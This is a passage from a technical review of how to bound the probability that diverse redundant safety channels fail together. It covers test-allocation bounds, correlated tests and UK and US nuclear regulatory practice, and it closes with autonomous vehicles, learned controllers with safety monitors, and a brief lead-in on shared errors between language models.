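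Another problem is that some channels measure only an approximate sign of danger. Littlewood and Rushby say that the quality of such a sign varies from one demand to another, so an assessor should treat it as a matter of reliability, not perfection. If, in one accident in 10,000, the temperature rises too late for program B to act in time, B is certain to fail on some demands, however good its code is. Its pnp is therefore 1, and the product bound is no better than pA. To claim more, the assessor would have to find out how often A also fails in those accidents.

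## Claims from separate channel tests, changed conditions and dependent tests, 2017 to 2023

Few channels are simple enough to argue that they are perfect, so most claims depend on tests. The black-box calculation assumes that testers can run the whole system, that test demands occur in the same proportions as they will in the plant, and that each result is independent of the others. Projects often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

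### Testing the channels apart

A test team may have the hardware for only one channel. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) report in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that this limited reliability testing of the protection systems at two British nuclear stations, Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C. They show that failure-free tests of the separate parts can still support a reliability claim for the complete system, whatever the dependence between the parts.

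For two channels the argument is short. Every system failure is a failure of both A and B, so if pAB is at least q, then pA and pB are at least q too. Suppose A passes NA tests and B passes NB, and the testers draw every demand independently from the operational profile. The chance of this result is

(1 − pA)^NA × (1 − pB)^NB ≤ (1 − q)^(NA + NB)

The right side is also the chance that a complete system with a pfd of q would pass NA + NB tests, so the numbers of tests on the two channels can be added together. To be 99% confident that pAB is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor needs about 46,052 tests in total, or 23,026 of each channel. With the tests of only one channel, the assessor could claim only that pAB is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ at the same confidence.

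Any other split of the 46,052 tests between the channels gives the same claim. For example, the testers could run them all on channel A, since the system cannot be worse than A. The result is a bound on the better channel, although the assessor need not know which channel that is. It does not account for diversity, so two identical channels would get the same figure. To claim a lower probability of failure, the assessor has to add a belief about how the channels fail together, such as NWTI.

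A project could save effort by generating 23,026 demands once and running them through both channels, but this would provide only half as much evidence as separate tests. A demand that A handles correctly cannot cause a common failure, so running B on it adds no information about pAB. In the worst case pA, pB and pAB all equal q, and the chance that neither channel fails on a shared demand is 1 − q, compared with (1 − q)² when each channel gets its own demand. The shared test then supports a bound on pAB of 10⁻⁴ with 90% confidence, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 99%.

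### Systems with other structures

For a system of any design, Bishop and Povyakalo list the smallest combinations of parts whose joint failure disables the system. They add up the failure-free tests of the parts in each combination and call the lowest total Nmin. With confidence 1 − α,

system pfd ≤ ln(1/α) / Nmin

In the worst case, the parts in the least-tested combination always fail together and nothing else fails, so tests of the other parts are irrelevant. A 1-out-of-2 system has only one such combination, A with B, and the formula gives the result above.

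The table shows which claims 3,000 tests can support at 95% confidence. The shared voter is a software unit that receives signals from both channels and can block a shutdown by itself.

| System | Tests of each part | Nmin | Bound on the pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels | any split | 3,000 | 0.001 |
| Two channels and a shared voter | 1,000 each | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| Two channels and a shared voter | voter 1,500, channels 750 each | 1,500 | 0.002 |
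| Three different channels, two of which must work | 1,000 each | 2,000 | 0.0015 |
| Three different channels, two of which must work | 100, 100 and 2,800 | 200 | 0.015 |
| Three identical channels, two of which must work | any split | 3,000 | 0.001 |

The bound is better for the three identical channels than for the three different ones. Identical channels contain the same faults, so testing one tests them all. With different channels, two might share a fault that the third lacks, and testing the third would never reveal it. The different channels may well fail less often in practice, but the tests alone are not enough to show this. Bishop and Povyakalo say that a limit on the proportion of common failures could lower the bound, though such a limit would be difficult to justify without further research.

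In less regular systems it is harder to decide which parts to test most. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, use linear programming to find the allocation of tests that maximises Nmin. In their example, one of five parts can disable the system by failing alone, and the others can do so only by failing in combination. The best plan for 20,000 tests gives 8,000 to the critical part, 4,000 to each of three others and none to the fifth. Compared with one of their earlier rules, this raises Nmin from 6,667 to 8,000 and lowers the 95% bound from 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴.

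### When the plant meets different demands

Testers choose how many pipe breaks and pump failures to simulate from estimates of how often each will occur. If those estimates are wrong, or another plant installs the same system, the usual bound no longer applies. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, a paper that a journal published in 2017, give a replacement based on demand classes. The assessor needs the number of failure-free tests in each class, n(i), and the probability of that class in operation, f(i). With confidence 1 − α,

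pfd ≤ ln(1/α) × the largest value of f(i) / n(i)

Let p(i) be the pfd in class i. A long run of successful tests limits the sum of n(i) × p(i) over all classes to about ln(1/α). Within that limit, the overall pfd is highest when the whole sum comes from the class with the highest f(i)/n(i). If the mix of tests matches operation, this ratio is 1/N in every class, where N is the total number of tests, and the result is the usual black-box bound.

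In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, and class 3 turns out to be much more common than expected:

| Class | Failure-free tests | Share of tests | Share in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

If operation had matched the tests, the 95% bound would have been 0.001. With the new shares it is 0.051, because six tests now have to cover a tenth of all demands. The formula is rather pessimistic for so few tests, and the exact bound is 0.040. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger gives about 0.006 for the same data, which is far too low. Bishop and Povyakalo print its result as 0.002, apparently because they left out the factor ln(1/α).

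A few extra tests of rare classes can protect against this. Adding 300 tests of class 3 restores the bound to 0.001 for the shares in the table. If the assessor does not know which class might gain ten percentage points, the worst case becomes growth in class 1, which gives a bound of 0.0023. With 300 extra tests in all five classes, or 50% more tests overall, the bound stays at 0.001 whichever class grows.

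The rule for separate channels also works within a class, because if both channels fail together with probability q on demands in that class, each channel's pfd there must be at least q. For a two-channel system, n(i) can therefore be the number of tests of A plus the number of tests of B in that class, and the extra tests of class 3 could use whichever channel is available. The mix of demands inside each class must still match operation, and a class with no tests adds its whole probability to the bound.

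### When one result predicts the next

The formulas above still assume that the test results are independent of one another. To allow for doubt about this, Salako and Zhao use a model with two unknowns. One is the pfd, written x here, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure on one test leads to a failure on the next. If λ equals x, the results are independent, and if λ is higher, failures and successes come in runs. The chance of n successes is

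(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

For small x, this is close to the chance of passing (1 − λ)n independent tests. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and an assessor needs about 460,000 successes to support a claim that would take 46,000 if the tests were independent. If λ is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ then has a 99.99% chance of passing all the tests, however many there are.

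The assessor does not know λ, but may be able to give a probability that successive results are positively correlated. The worst prior consistent with that probability puts all the doubt on λ = 1 and on pfds just above the claim. Doubt about negative correlation, where a failure makes the next one less likely, hardly changes the result when there are no failures.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, solve the problem for an assessor who can state only a few beliefs. In one example, the assessor starts 75% sure that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim 10⁻⁴. The table applies their solution with a 5% doubt about independence. In the last column, the assessor is instead 75% sure that the system is perfect.

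| Failure-free tests | Confidence in 10⁻⁴, assuming independence | With 5% doubt | With 5% doubt and a possibly perfect system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 46,000 | 99.5% | 90% | 94% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |

Confidence in the third column peaks at about 90% and then falls towards zero. Even a good system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ has only a 5% chance of passing all of 300,000 independent tests. If a system does pass them all, the more likely explanation is that something is wrong with the tests. For example, the demands may all be easy, or the equipment that checks the results may miss failures.

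A perfect system would pass any number of tests, so in the last column further successes never reduce confidence. But they cannot raise it above a limit of approximately θ/(θ + φ), where θ is the prior probability of perfection and φ is the doubt. An assessor who starts with θ at 75% and wants 99% confidence therefore needs φ to be below about 0.8%, however many tests the system passes.

Total dependence between tests is an extreme assumption for a reactor protection system. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that such a system normally resets after a trip, so its software starts each test in the same state. If testers also select each demand independently, there is little reason to expect long runs of the same result. A fault in the equipment that judges the results is harder to rule out, and it would affect the tests of both channels if the channels shared that equipment.

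Salako and Zhao find that a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence in a system than none, because an isolated failure followed by successes would rule out total dependence between test results. A nuclear regulator is unlikely to welcome that evidence, but testers could get some of the same reassurance by running a deliberately faulty version of the program and checking that the equipment reports the failures.

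Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the model cannot represent software updates or stressful conditions that return at certain times of year.

### Replacing a channel with a better one

Plants outlive their computers, so operators eventually have to replace a channel. The old channel may have decades of records and the new one only a short test. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask what the old record can contribute if the assessor has confidence c that the new system's pfd is no higher than the old one's. Regulators elsewhere already use arguments of this type. For example, French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the previous one.

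If the assessor knows the old pfd exactly, the calculation is the same as for the expert who could state only one point of the prior. The old pfd is the stated value, and c is the confidence in it. Even an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse can claim only the old pfd, even if the new system is much better.

Littlewood and colleagues show that when the old system's pfd is uncertain, using the assessor's distribution for it as the prior for the new system is optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. In the earlier example, an even chance of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ led to an average pfd of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ after 3,000 successful tests. Lowering the worse value to 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ raised that average to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. If the first prior describes the old system, the second could describe an improved replacement, so the improved system can have a higher predicted pfd after passing the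 same tests.

In a two-channel system, improving one channel may also make the pair less reliable. Suppose the old channel B had a pfd of 10⁻³ but never failed together with A. The new B has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, but fails only on demands where A fails too. B's pfd is ten times lower, but pAB has risen from zero to 10⁻⁴. Confidence in the new channel therefore does not justify the same confidence in the system. The assessor can still count A's failure-free tests towards the system claim, because A has not changed, and can add the new B's failure-free tests.

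The same type of belief can help when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies it to an autonomous vehicle that moves to an area where 9% of driving scenarios are adverse, down from 14%. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, confidence that the vehicle meets its target is 84%. Adding 1,000 from the old area raises confidence to about 90%, where it levels off. In this example, evidence from the new area supports the claim much more strongly than evidence from the old area, even though the new area seems easier.

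### Building confidence from operation so far

Operation can provide the missing evidence if the operator begins on a small scale. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this for aircraft. The Airbus A320 family had by then made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might number only about a thousand. But initial certification needs only enough confidence for the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months, not for the whole life of the type. Their safe operation then supports flying a larger fleet in the next six months.

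In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) develop this into a way of managing the introduction of a new type of system, using autonomous vehicles as their example. They aim to keep the risk acceptable at every stage while the operating record grows.

The assessor who is 90% sure that a system is perfect can show how the stages depend on one another. The worst-case chance of a failure in the next stage depends on how long that stage is compared with the failure-free record so far:

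| Length of the next stage | Worst-case chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| a tenth of the record | 0.4% |
| equal to the record | 2.6% |
| ten times the record | 7.3% |
| any length, with no record yet | 10% |

An operator who expands slowly therefore keeps the risk of each stage low, and the chance that the system ever fails is at most 10%. The evidence is weakest at the start, when the system has no operating record and the people exposed depend entirely on the 90% and any earlier tests. The operator also has to repeat the calculation for each stage, because the worst prior depends on the number of future demands.

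This approach suits vehicles and aircraft better than reactors. With one demand a year on each reactor, 40 reactors would need 25 years to accumulate 1,000 demands, which simulated tests could cover in a day. A software update also interrupts the operating record, and the assessor then has to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one.

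## How much credit nuclear regulators and standards have allowed, 1990s to 2026

Nuclear regulators have had to license plants without an agreed way to measure how likely two protection systems are to fail together. They have relied partly on limits on any single reliability claim and partly on judgements about how the systems differ.

### Sizewell B

At Sizewell B, which began operating in 1995, the primary protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, and a hard-wired secondary system backs it up. Together they needed a pfd of 10⁻⁷. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the typical breakdown as 10⁻³ for the primary system times 10⁻⁴ for the secondary. Justifying such a low figure was a major issue during design and construction, and the argument relied on the claim that the secondary system was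 simple and based on hardware.

Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the primary system's software was free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the system also tests its own hardware and manages its spare equipment, which keeps it available but makes it complex. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes two systems, each with four redundant sets of equipment, that act when two of their four sets signal the need. This redundancy guards against broken parts but not against shared design faults.

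The figure of 10⁻⁷ can apply only to accidents that both systems cover. A minister's answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, described a primary system designed to protect against all faults and a secondary system for "the less unlikely faults". Rare events need less protection. If an event happens once a year and the pair has a pfd of 10⁻⁷, protection will fail about once in ten million years. Protection will fail equally rarely for an event that happens once in 10,000 years if only the primary system covers it, with a pfd of 10⁻³.

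According to a later answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. Littlewood and Wright described a test of 5,000 demands, probably on this system, since the one they described had the same target and the same kind of backup. Passing 5,000 demands supports a pfd of about 9 × 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence, which was enough for the primary system's own target. The test did not measure how often the secondary system would fail on the same demands.

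Multiplying 10⁻³ by 10⁻⁴ is easier to defend here than for two software systems. The two figures can be multiplied if the secondary system fails only because parts break, and those parts are equally likely to break on any demand of a given type. Under Littlewood and Rushby's later argument about channels that may be perfect, the assessor would also have to be at least 99.99% sure that the secondary system had no design faults. With 99% confidence, the bound for the pair would be about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher than the requirement. The secondary system's simplicity therefore had to justify very high confidence, and the method for expressing that confidence as a probability came only after the station was running.

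ONR (2025) reported on the operator's third periodic safety review of the station and judged 12 of 15 assessments adequate, including all the engineering ones. It also found that the operator had not reviewed parts of the safety case as thoroughly as good practice required.

### The EPR and its three systems

The UK EPR is a pressurised water reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA submitted for British approval. Its original design relied on two computer-based systems for protection. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) records why the regulator objected.

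One objection was to the reliability figures. EDF and AREVA claimed a pfd of 10⁻⁵ for the common processing parts of the main Protection System and 10⁻⁴ for the platform that ran the other system. The first claim went beyond the normal limit of 10⁻⁴ for a computer-based system, and the second was at that limit. ONR's assessor thought both claims would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate".

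The architecture was also a problem, because the same company had originally developed both computer-based systems and there were many connections between them. Less important systems could send signals that changed what the Protection System was permitted to do, whereas in British practice information normally flows only from a safety system to systems of a lower class.

When EDF and AREVA put weaker, more credible reliability figures into the risk analysis, the estimated risk from the plant approached or exceeded the regulator's basic safety levels, so changing the figures alone was not enough. In April 2009 the regulator raised a formal issue, and the companies agreed to change the design.

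| System | Technology | Original pfd claim | Revised pfd claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection System | computers | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Safety and process automation systems | computers of another make | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Non-Computerised Safety System | no computers | not in the design | 10⁻³ |

Multiplying all the figures in either column gives 10⁻⁹, so the nominal total is unchanged, but it now depends much less on software. An assessor who gave no credit to the automation systems could still multiply 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻³ and reach 10⁻⁷, the figure required at Sizewell B.

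The revised claims for the two computer-based systems, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², are the same figures that engineers multiplied in the case Littlewood and Povyakalo describe. Littlewood and Povyakalo do not name the system in that case, and the matching figures do not prove that it was the EPR.

### Accepting the three figures together

ONR asked EDF and AREVA to justify the figures for the three systems both separately and "in combination". The companies produced a graded list of diversity criteria. The criteria for the people involved, for example, required different designers at the first level and, at the second, separate management teams that had no direct communication but could work for the same company.

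A comparison of the two computer platforms found that they shared some hardware and software components. EDF and AREVA undertook to replace some of these, including firmware in one platform and a communications chip in the other. The comparison was useful because a shared component can make both systems fail together, and engineers can remove it. It does not measure how likely the systems are to fail together once the shared components are gone.

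Some equipment also served more than one system. The modules that conditioned sensor signals could supply all three, and ONR warned that they might cause supposedly diverse systems to fail together. If such a module failed dangerously on one demand in a million, the pfd of the whole arrangement could be no better than 10⁻⁶ for demands that depended on it, even if multiplying the three systems' pfds gave a lower figure. EDF and AREVA proposed different modules for conditioning the sensor signals and for controlling the actuators.

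Their first document on independence outlined what a demonstration would need but did not provide one. A rewritten version covered the connections between the systems, electrical isolation, power supplies and ventilation. ONR found the rewritten version satisfactory at that stage of the design and concluded that the submissions supported claiming the reliabilities in combination. ONR required the operator to complete the demonstration before the equipment arrived on site.

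The evidence was mostly about keeping the systems apart and building them differently. Such evidence can rule out many causes of common failure, but it does not measure pAB. ONR's acceptance is best understood as a judgement that the known links between the systems had been, or would be, dealt with.

### Five thousand tests or fifty thousand

According to ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, EDF and AREVA proposed 5,000 tests on the Protection System's equipment and would investigate 50,000 simulated tests as research. But ONR expected 50,000 tests and asked the companies to work out how long these would take.

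The difference matters because the claim was 10⁻⁴, which takes about 46,000 failure-free tests to support with 99% confidence.

EDF and AREVA eventually agreed to 50,000 statistical tests. The Protection System has four divisions, or redundant sets of equipment, which do not all perform exactly the same functions. The plan was to run 46,500 tests on a rig configured as one division and 500 on each of the other three configurations. The remaining 2,000 would target functions that not every division performs. The tests on the first configuration alone are just enough for 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is no worse than 10⁻⁴, provided that none of them fails and they represent real demands.

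ONR accepted the plan in 2013 and required the operator to carry it out before raising the reactor's power. The tests cover only the Protection System, so they support its own reliability figure but provide no evidence of diversity. Under the rule for separate channels, they also bound the pfd of the complete arrangement, but only at 10⁻⁴, not 10⁻⁷.

### Limits on a claim

ONR's current guidance sorts computer-based systems into three classes by their importance to safety. For each class, it gives a pfd that a safety case can normally start from and the lowest pfd that an applicant with stronger evidence can claim.

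| Class | Initial pfd | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, most important | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the lowest figure that current techniques can justify for a single computer-based system, though it allows that better techniques might one day support a lower one. To claim any of these values, the operator has to show that the developers worked to a high standard and that independent experts have examined the finished system. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but it expects the case for the software to rest mainly on engineering evidence. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software is similarly cautious and describes achieving a software reliability level as "less demonstrable than other requirements".

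The limits assume a confidence of 95% to 99%. A plant's risk model normally uses best estimates instead, which ONR takes to mean 50% confidence, and for this purpose an operator may sometimes use a software pfd below 10⁻⁴. If a system passes 46,000 tests, the results support a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 50%. With a uniform prior, the mean pfd is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵.

ONR also limits how far designers can combine small claims. A claim of 0.3 or higher does not need the full demonstration, so a designer might multiply three claims of 0.3 for control systems to reach 0.027. ONR is concerned that a shared software fault could defeat several of these systems at once, so it expects all such systems in one accident sequence to contribute no better than about 0.1 between them.

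ONR writes that whether the pfds of two complex computer-based systems can be multiplied "remains an open question despite significant research". Because the credit for one such system is limited, ONR expects the secondary system to be simple and hardware-based if the plant needs a pfd below 10⁻⁴ and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material.

In 2011 Littlewood and Rushby thought both channels would probably soon use software, even in nuclear protection systems. British assessments have continued to favour hardware for the backup. For the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, ONR accepted that a hardware-based secondary platform gave adequate diversity. ONR also reported that the applicant had found significant shortfalls against the class 1 standard in how its main digital platform was produced. The hardware system would be useful even if the applicant corrected all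 these shortfalls, because the software might still contain an unknown fault.

### The beta factor

IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, describes another way to give partial credit to redundant equipment. Let beta (β) be the fraction of a channel's failures that share a cause with the other channel. If both channels have the same pfd, p, and all their other failures are independent, then

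pAB = β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

With p at 10⁻⁴ and β at 0.05, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is about 9 × 10⁻⁹. The pair's pfd is therefore about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 20 times better than one channel but 500 times worse than the 10⁻⁸ that independence would give. The β term makes up almost all of this total, so improving each channel tenfold improves the pair only about tenfold.

The standard provides the method for hardware, where engineers can score features such as physical separation and consult records of similar equipment. For software, β is nearly the same as pAB/pA, the ratio that the database studies could not determine by counting shared faults. An assessor who knew β for a particular pair would already know how much reliability the second channel adds.

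Knight and Leveson's programs show that an average can be a poor guide to a particular pair. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, calculate that pairs with one program from each university had an average pfd of 1.09 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 7.02 × 10⁻⁴ for a single program. The ratio gives a β of about 0.016, so assuming 0.05 would have looked cautious, but the ratio for program 7 paired with program 12 was 1.

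There is also no good reason to apply the average to a better project. The pairs had a pfd 64 times lower than the average program's, but 30 times higher than independence would predict. Suppose that two new teams write programs 100 times more reliable. The average pair will have a pfd of about 10⁻⁷ if the factor of 64 stays the same, or 10⁻⁹ if the factor of 30 does. Popov and colleagues find no clear theory that favours either assumption.

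Before any tests, a β of 0.05 happens to give almost the same figure as a 5% doubt about NWTI. The beta factor assumes that 5% of each channel's failures are shared, while the doubt allows a 5% chance that all of the better channel's failures are shared. Successful tests of the pair can reduce the figure based on doubt, but the beta formula does not take test results into account.

### The American question

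The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy in 1993 that requires an applicant to assume that a common fault disables the digital protection system during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and to show that the plant would still cope. If it would not, the plant needs a different means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to disable.

For the reactor example, this means assuming that program A fails and asking whether B alone is enough. The assessor does not need to multiply pA by pB, and a backup is required even if pA is low. But someone still has to judge dependence qualitatively, by deciding whether the backup is unlikely to share A's fault. The analysis also doesn't estimate how often both programs will fail, which the plant's risk model needs.

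In 2023 the NRC widened the policy to let applicants use risk information to justify measures other than diversity. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the American nuclear industry, had proposed another route in a draft guide for upgrades to the most safety-significant systems (NEI, 2021). The operator would present a structured argument giving "reasonable assurance" that the software had no design defects that could cause a common failure. This resembles a claim that a channel is perfect, but without a pnp to show how much doubt remains.

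The NRC has taken part in the international task force's meetings since 2009. It publishes the task force's common position as a technical reference but does not endorse it for its own regulatory use.

### Does diversity lower the risk of missing the target?

A company deciding whether to pay for a second software team can manage with a less exact answer than a regulator can. Popov and colleagues point out that a technique that achieves its aim in 99 products out of 100 may be a good investment, because the successful products can pay for the extra work on the other one. But a regulator may be assessing the one product where the technique failed.

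They also argue that the average pfd is often the wrong thing for a developer to reduce. The average is useful if failures are frequent and each causes some loss. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the relevant measure is the chance that the system will run for its whole life without one. If a contract or licence limits the pfd, the developer's risk is that the finished system will exceed that limit.

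Using two separate teams reduces that last risk, because the system can miss the target only if both channels miss it. If the teams work in isolation and each has a 10% chance of missing the target, the system has at most a 1% chance of missing it. In the toy plant, 70% of single programs missed the target, so 49% of pairs did (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

Multiplying is safe here even though the programs may fail on the same demands. The 10% is the chance that a team will produce a poor program, and one isolated team's mistakes do not affect how well the other works. A shared specification can make the two outcomes dependent. If half of the 10% comes from a bad specification that would make both programs poor, the limit for the pair rises from 1% to about 5%.

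The developer can also require the teams to use different methods. Popov and colleagues show that this is a robust choice in terms of its worst-case effects when nobody knows which method will work better. A small example illustrates why. Suppose that one method has a 5% chance of missing the target and the other 20%, but the developer does not know which is which:

| Methods used for the two programs | Largest chance that the pair misses the target |
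|---|---|
| Both by the better method | 0.25% |
| One by each method | 1% |
| Both by the poorer method | 4% |

If a developer picks one method at random and uses it for both programs, the average risk is about 2.1%. Using both methods halves that risk and avoids the worst outcome. A developer who knew which method was better, and wanted only to lower this limit, would use that method for both programs.

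The 1% is the chance that the finished pair is worse than the target. It does not limit how much worse, so the regulator cannot turn it into a pfd for the pair. It does at least give a developer a reason to pay for diversity, even if the developer cannot later show that the channels are independent.

### Fixed limits and arguments about the particular system

The EPR provides the best argument for a fixed limit. EDF and AREVA had a strong incentive to defend figures that the plant's risk analysis needed but that ONR did not believe anyone could substantiate. Under a case-by-case approach, they might have spent years arguing for 10⁻⁵. The limit led them to add a non-computerised system, which protects the plant even if the software is less reliable than everyone thinks. A developer who knows the limit at the start can also design for it while the architecture is still easy to change.

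A limit can still mislead people who treat it as a measurement. A system in class 1 does not necessarily have a pfd of 10⁻⁴, so the assessor needs evidence for the particular system even when the claim is exactly at the limit. Littlewood and Povyakalo criticise standards such as IEC 61508 for treating the reliability figures attached to their safety integrity levels as certain.

Fixed figures can also distort a risk model. A research report for ONR found that analysts lack guidance on making best estimates for software, so software failures may artificially dominate the results. Suppose a model assigns 10⁻⁴ to common software failure and 10⁻⁶ to everything else that could stop the protection working. Software then accounts for 99% of the total, and a tenfold improvement in the hardware hardly changes it. If the software is really much better than 10⁻⁴, the model can lead analysts to overlook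 improvements that would matter.

The main weakness of a fixed limit is that it ignores good evidence about a particular pair of systems. Two software systems that have passed 50,000 tests together get no more credit than two that have passed none, although there is clearly more reason to trust the first pair. Littlewood and Povyakalo's method would give the first pair credit for those tests, given a stated level of doubt about NWTI.

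ONR lists their paper among the key research on this problem and still expects a simple hardware backup. That expectation seems reasonable while a plant is being designed, because nobody has a good record for judging whether the doubt is 5% or 40%, and a hardware backup makes the answer less important. It is less convincing for two existing software systems with long joint records. In that case, the regulator could keep 10⁻⁴ as the starting point and let the operator argue for a lower figure, provided the operator states the doubt openly and claims no lower than the joint tests and channel figures can support.

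## Machine-learned channels and natural demands, 2019 to 2026

Engineers train a machine-learned component by running an algorithm that adjusts a neural network's parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules the network follows. Once training stops, the network still handles some demands and mishandles others, so pA, pB and pAB keep their meaning. But engineers can rarely prove that a trained network is correct, so claims about it depend more on tests. This section considers demands that come from traffic or ordinary use, not demands chosen to defeat the system.

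### Miles without a death

In the United States, human drivers had about one fatal accident per 92 million miles in 2013. A widely cited RAND Corporation study used classical statistics to calculate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are as safe.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied conservative Bayesian inference to the same question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Before the road tests, their assessor states a degree of confidence that the vehicle meets its engineering goal of being 100 times safer than a human driver. The assessor also states a belief that the rate of fatal accidents cannot be below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since tyres and engines sometimes fail even if the software is perfect. The last column applies their formula to the same claim after one death.

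| Belief before the road tests | Miles needed with no death | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of the goal | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| 10% sure of the goal | 476 million | 2.0 billion |
| Uniform prior | 275 million | 435 million |

Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by the time of the paper, so 69 million was feasible. An assessor who is initially 50% confident that the goal is met needs about as many miles as in the RAND study. An assessor with less initial confidence needs more miles under the conservative method.

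A single death greatly weakens the claim because the worst prior then places the 90% at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where even one death would be almost impossible. The result therefore depends on a floor that nobody can measure. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would cut the 1.6 billion miles to about 0.9 billion.

The 90% confidence also needs to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation and verifying a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle and may not need machine learning. Most of the confidence then comes from the subsystem, a channel that may be perfect, and little from the learned driver.

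The model treats each mile as a separate test. A vehicle does not reset after every mile as a protection system does after it trips, so the doubt Salako and Zhao formalised about whether tests are independent is more serious here. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) also fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's records of human drivers taking over. The 2020 paper recommends using such trends to plan tests but argues against basing safety decisions on them.

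### A learned controller and its monitor

A learned controller with a simple safety monitor resembles a 1-out-of-2 system, since an accident requires the controller to do something dangerous and the monitor to miss it. Engineers may retrain the controller many times while the monitor stays the same. Zhao and colleagues point out that retraining changes which failures the monitor has to catch.

Suppose the controller mishandles 1,000 demands in a million and the monitor catches all but ten of them. Retraining then makes the controller about ten times better:

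| Controller | Demands it mishandles | Caught by the monitor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1,000 | 990 (99%) | 10 |
| After retraining, no new failures | 100 | 90 (90%) | 10 |
| After retraining, 20 new failures | 120 | 90 (75%) | 30 |

In the second row, the system is no better, although the controller has improved a great deal. In the third row, the system is three times worse, even though the controller fails far less often than before. This pattern is quite likely if engineers add the cases in which the monitor raised an alarm to the training data, because doing so mostly removes failures that the monitor already caught.

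An assessor who measured the monitor's 99% with the old controller cannot use it for the new one. But the monitor's probability of non-perfection (pnp) does not change when engineers retrain the controller, so the assessor can multiply it by the new controller's failure probability.

### Two classifiers

Many learned components are binary classifiers, which answer yes or no to a question such as whether there is an obstacle ahead. A classifier can miss a real obstacle or report one that is not there. A pair of classifiers therefore has two probabilities of common failure, one for roads with an obstacle and one for clear roads. Suppose each classifier misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 2% of clear roads. These are the possible results for the pair, allowing for any degree of dependence:

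| The vehicle brakes if | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| either classifier reports an obstacle | 0 to 1% | 2 to 4% |
| both classifiers report an obstacle | 1 to 2% | 0 to 2% |

*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes another arrangement, in which two different networks vote and the output is "undecided" if they disagree. This helps only if the vehicle can do something safe when the networks disagree. The networks can also agree on a wrong answer.

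Salako has also applied conservative Bayesian inference to binary classifiers. An assessment of a classifier has to consider how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a missed obstacle does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. If one classifier makes only misses, on one image in 10,000, and another makes only false alarms, on one image in 100, their expected harm is equal, even though the first is wrong 100 times less often.

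### Measuring shared errors among language models

Both channels may use large language models, for example when one model answers questions and another checks the answers. Several studies have measured how often such models make the same mistakes.

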